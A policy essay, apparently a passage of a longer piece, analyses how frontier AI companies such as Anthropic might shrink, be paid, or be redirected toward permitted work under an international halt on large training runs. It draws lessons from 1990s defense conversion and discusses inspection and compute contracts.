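OpenAI's finances looked much weaker in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a leaked financial statement, verified by the Financial Times, that shows revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. At that revenue, OpenAI would have had to cut its costs by more than 60 percent to break even, so halting research alone might not have been enough. Google, by contrast, has large businesses, such as search, that don't depend on selling access to a frontier model. The same agreement could therefore threaten one company's survival while causing another only a minor loss.

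Investors expect Anthropic's business to grow much larger. Sacra puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion and its annualized revenue at the end of October at $80 billion, so investors were paying about 19 times annual revenue. Some of the growth they expect could come from wider use of existing models. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in about a year.

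But new models are central to Anthropic's plans. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An agreement like MIRI's would ban much of this work for both Anthropic and its rivals.

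### Moving data centers from training to serving

Chips that train models can usually run them too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. This suggests some of its capacity already switches between training and serving customers. Because a data center can usually be switched to other work, it is more like a closed military base than a weapons plant.

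The network is the least reusable part of a training cluster. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while serving customers requires much less communication between chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could therefore require slower connections, so that the chips could still be used to serve customers but not to train large models. Inspectors would probably have to allow fast connections within small groups of chips, because the biggest models need several chips to process a single request.

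Finding enough customers might be harder. If less than a third of Anthropic's computing served customers in early 2026, using all of it for them would more than triple their capacity. Revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If usage kept growing at that rate, customers would need three times as much capacity in about nine months. Anthropic also spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing that quarter, which suggests it had little spare capacity. But new models helped produce this growth, and it might slow once Anthropic stopped releasing them.

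Several companies would also free computing capacity at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, when the total was equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips. Releasing even half of OpenAI's share would add the equivalent of about 1 to 1.5 million H100s to the market. The price of computing would probably fall, but companies with long contracts would keep paying the old price.

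According to Sacra, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases under such contracts as of its November filing, including $70 billion due within 12 months. That $70 billion equals 87 percent of its annual revenue at the October rate. Earlier reports gave lower totals, such as $567 billion (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and $630 billion (Tully), probably because they counted fewer contracts.

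Tully found that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70 percent of the $630 billion. The title of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, implies that the company's customers have much more freedom to leave. It is uncertain whether a legal ban on large training runs would release Anthropic from any of these payments.

### A hypothetical company after a halt

A hypothetical example shows how a halt could help a company at first and hurt it later. Suppose a company has revenue of 100, spends 50 on serving customers and running the business, and spends 60 on research and training, so it loses 10. A halt then cuts research and training to 15.

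| | Before the halt | After the halt | After one price cut of 20% | After a second price cut of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Serving cost | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Research and training | 60 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Profit if serving cost stays the same | −10 | 35 | 15 | −1 |
| Profit if serving cost also falls 20% a year | −10 | 35 | 25 | 17 |

The halt turns a loss of 10 into a profit of 35 without any new products. No contractor that lost its weapons orders could expect anything similar. But if prices fall by 20 percent a year while sales volume and serving costs stay the same, the AI company's profit disappears by the second year. If serving costs fall at the same rate as prices, the company still makes 17.

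The starting figures are close to Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, when research cost about 60 and everything else about 44. But less than half of that 44 was computing for customers. The rest would include office staff and sales, and those costs don't fall when chips become more efficient.

Selling more would help only for a while. To keep revenue at 100 while prices fell by 20 percent a year, the company would have to sell 25 percent more each year. If its cost per unit stayed the same, serving would cost 62.5 in the first year and 78 in the second, and profit would fall to 22.5 and then to 7.

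The saving of 45 also assumes that the company can stop paying for the chips it used for training. Suppose 30 of the 45 is for chips it can neither cancel nor use. Its profit after the halt would be 5, and the first price cut would turn that into a loss of 15. For a company with contracts like Anthropic's, the terms of those contracts could matter more than the decline in prices.

It's hard to predict how fast prices would fall. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million, or a little over 3 percent, between the second and third quarters of 2026. That would be about 13 percent a year if it continued. After a halt, price competition could become weaker or stronger. Rivals could no longer catch up by training better models, which would protect the leader. But companies with models of similar quality would have little except price to compete on, and all of them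 might have spare chips. The hypothetical company also needs serving costs to keep falling if it is to stay profitable, and the agreement's restrictions on chip design and on algorithms for running models would slow that fall.

Even the good first year would disappoint shareholders. At a profit margin of 35 percent, revenue of $80 billion would produce $28 billion before tax. A company worth $1.5 trillion would be selling for about 54 times that profit, a price that makes sense only if investors expect profits to grow enormously. A halt could therefore make an AI company profitable and still destroy much of its market value. Managers and employees who own a lot of stock would share that loss.

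### Letting companies shrink and paying them to close capacity

Supporters of market adjustment would let AI companies cut their research staff, keep running existing models and return the savings to shareholders. General Dynamics made its shareholders rich by shrinking in the 1990s. An AI company might find shrinking even easier, because it would already have a large civilian business.

After the Cold War, surplus weapons assembly lines stayed open because members of Congress protected them. An AI company might similarly only pretend to shrink, keeping its research team together and its training clusters connected in the hope that the agreement would soon end. Its shareholders would stand to gain hundreds of billions of dollars if the agreement ended, so they would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

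The draft would make it hard to lobby for higher limits, because the United States and China could each veto a change. But MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, explains that any country could withdraw with 12 months' notice. Lobbyists would therefore need to persuade only one government to withdraw.

Sapolsky and Gholz wanted to solve this problem for weapons plants by paying to close and demolish them. The equivalent for AI would be to pay a company for steps that are hard to reverse, such as removing the fast connections between chips or destroying surplus chips. The draft already requires inspectors to supervise the destruction of chips. If a company's finances resemble the hypothetical ones, a government shouldn't need to pay it just to stop its research. But the government might have to help with contracts for chips that nobody can use, which could be very expensive. Anthropic's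 commitments alone are more than 50 times what the federal conversion programs of the 1990s cost, before adjusting for inflation.

Paying researchers would cost far less. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a group in the hundreds is critical to building frontier models. Paying all 5,000 of them $1 million a year to do permitted work would cost a government $5 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly twice that on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

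The reason for paying leading AI researchers would also differ from the 1990s. Unlike many displaced defense workers, they would probably find well-paid work easily. The concern is that some might find it in a country outside the agreement, or with a small group developing methods that need few chips. Under the draft, officials would track where former frontier researchers work. If many of them moved abroad, or if a company kept paying for a large idle training cluster and a full research staff, governments would have reason to think the capacity hadn't really been shut down.

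### Buying permitted products

Advocates of planned conversion want to use public money to create demand for permitted work. Contractors in the 1960s moved easily into work that NASA paid for, while the TRP's cleaner bus engine had no public buyer. These cases suggest that AI researchers would also move into work that had paying customers.

But AI companies already have customers for chatbots and coding tools. If a government bought more of these, it would mostly be paying companies for what they were doing anyway. Government orders would make more difference in areas where the draft encourages research and there are few private customers so far.

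Scientific research is one such area. Sacra reports that Anthropic has not disclosed any commercially significant revenue from it. In September 2026 the company described a project in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system. The agents used 210 million tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. Even at $50 per million, the output price of the most expensive model Sacra lists, the project would have brought in only $10,500.

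A company can't replace billions of dollars of frontier research by selling tokens to biologists. To support a large research team, a health agency would have to pay for something more valuable, such as a promising drug or a diagnostic test that works in hospitals. It would also have to keep paying for years, because laboratory experiments and clinical trials take much longer than running a model.

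In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research budget ran at an annual rate of about $19.5 billion. Replacing all of it with public orders would cost more each year than the whole federal conversion effort cost in five years, before adjusting for inflation. A government wouldn't need to replace the part that pays for training chips, but it would still need a much bigger program than the TRP.

The program could easily turn into a subsidy. Agencies might buy general-purpose AI services, because these are available immediately, and report the spending as redirection, as officials in the 1990s relabeled existing research as conversion. Governments could check by counting how many former frontier researchers had moved to permitted products. If sales to government rose but that number didn't, the orders would be supporting the companies without redirecting them.

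Public orders could also be too few or too varied to support a business, as Boeing found with its trolley cars. Hospitals or school districts might ask for dozens of incompatible AI systems. A product would have too few orders if, after several years, its only buyer was still the agency that had paid to develop it.

### Funding permitted and restricted work together

Supporters of civil-military integration wanted the same companies to serve both civilian and military markets. The equivalent for AI would be to fund permitted and restricted research in the same organization. One group at a company might develop medical models while another group did monitored research on how general-purpose models behave. This could cover only restricted research that the draft would allow under monitoring rather than ban.

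There are good reasons to combine the two kinds of work. The same researchers and chips can do both, and people who study the safety of powerful models need access to those models. Many suppliers in the 1990s moved workers and machines between military and civilian jobs with little trouble.

This ease of sharing also makes the approach risky for AI. A factory inspector can tell a tank part from a packaging-machine part, at least from the paperwork, but it is much harder to tell whether an experiment will improve only a medical model or all large models. A company could describe research on better training methods as part of a drug-discovery project. It could also sincerely try to make its service cheaper and discover a technique that makes training cheaper too.

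The federal programs of the 1990s had trouble labeling work as civilian or military, even though they had no agreement to enforce. When the Pentagon's earlier dual-use programs drifted toward military products, the only loss was some of the civilian benefit the government had hoped for.

If AI research drifted toward banned work, the agreement could fail. Suppose restricted research continued under permitted labels and the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year. After four years, a company could achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP what had once taken 81 times as much. Inspectors might find every training run within the limit while the models continued to improve.

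Companies might be able to do banned research with existing models, which the draft would still let them run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues concentrated on monitoring training because existing models didn't seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption looks less safe given Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's plans a year later, which is that the company intends its models to help build their successors. Sacra also cites a report that Anthropic's 15-person chip team was using Claude for engineering and design work, and the draft would restrict designing more efficient AI chips.

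The 1990s lesson about integration has to be reversed for AI. Supporters of integration saw separate accounting systems and production lines as waste, and for circuit boards they were often right. For AI, separate staff, chips and records may be worth their cost because inspectors could see which group was doing what. The draft would also place American and Chinese auditors in some organizations that used to do AI research, and would allow only approved techniques in larger training runs.

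Inspectors could watch for models built for a narrow purpose that also get better at unrelated tasks, clusters of training runs just below a limit, and teams that keep reaching the same results with less computing. None of these would prove a violation, but each would justify a closer look at the researchers' work.

### Slowing down and redirecting

The share of revenue that a company spends on frontier research would be a poor measure of its progress toward permitted work, because the share can fall when revenue grows, even if no work has been redirected. Defense dependency was a poor measure of conversion for the same reason. Epoch AI estimated, from press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, or about 91 percent of its revenue. In the first half of 2026, all of its computing cost 55 percent of revenue, so the share for research and training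 was at most that. The company hadn't redirected any work, and its spending on research computing had risen, but its revenue had grown faster. Governments would learn more from the number of researchers and the amount of computing that had moved to permitted work.

By that standard, the steps companies and Congress took in 2026 were about slowing or controlling frontier development, and hardly at all about redirecting it. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had taken the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay is therefore some evidence that the company will make a sacrifice on its own.

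The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's pause in large-scale training would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller experiments and planned to resume large-scale training. An AI company that pauses between models is not converting, just as a defense contractor was not converting when it kept its engineers waiting for the next weapons order.

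Anthropic's managers could probably go further. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. It also describes a trust that can generally choose a majority of the directors and whose members have no financial interest in the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh profits against a public purpose, which it defines as developing advanced AI responsibly. Outside investors would find it harder to influence Anthropic than the contractors they pressed to specialize in the 1990s. But to redirect the company, the founders would have to give up the plan on which they had just sold shares, and they might lose employees who had joined to build frontier models.

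Congress was considering ways to limit frontier development by law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One was the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with a single Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators with that access could help enforce an agreement like MIRI's and might notice banned research under a permitted label, but they wouldn't give the researchers other work to do.

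Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and the first conversion money of the 1990s took just as long to arrive. A government that expected to limit frontier AI could use such a delay to find out which chip contracts companies could cancel, and to get agencies to commit to buying particular permitted products before the researchers needed the work.
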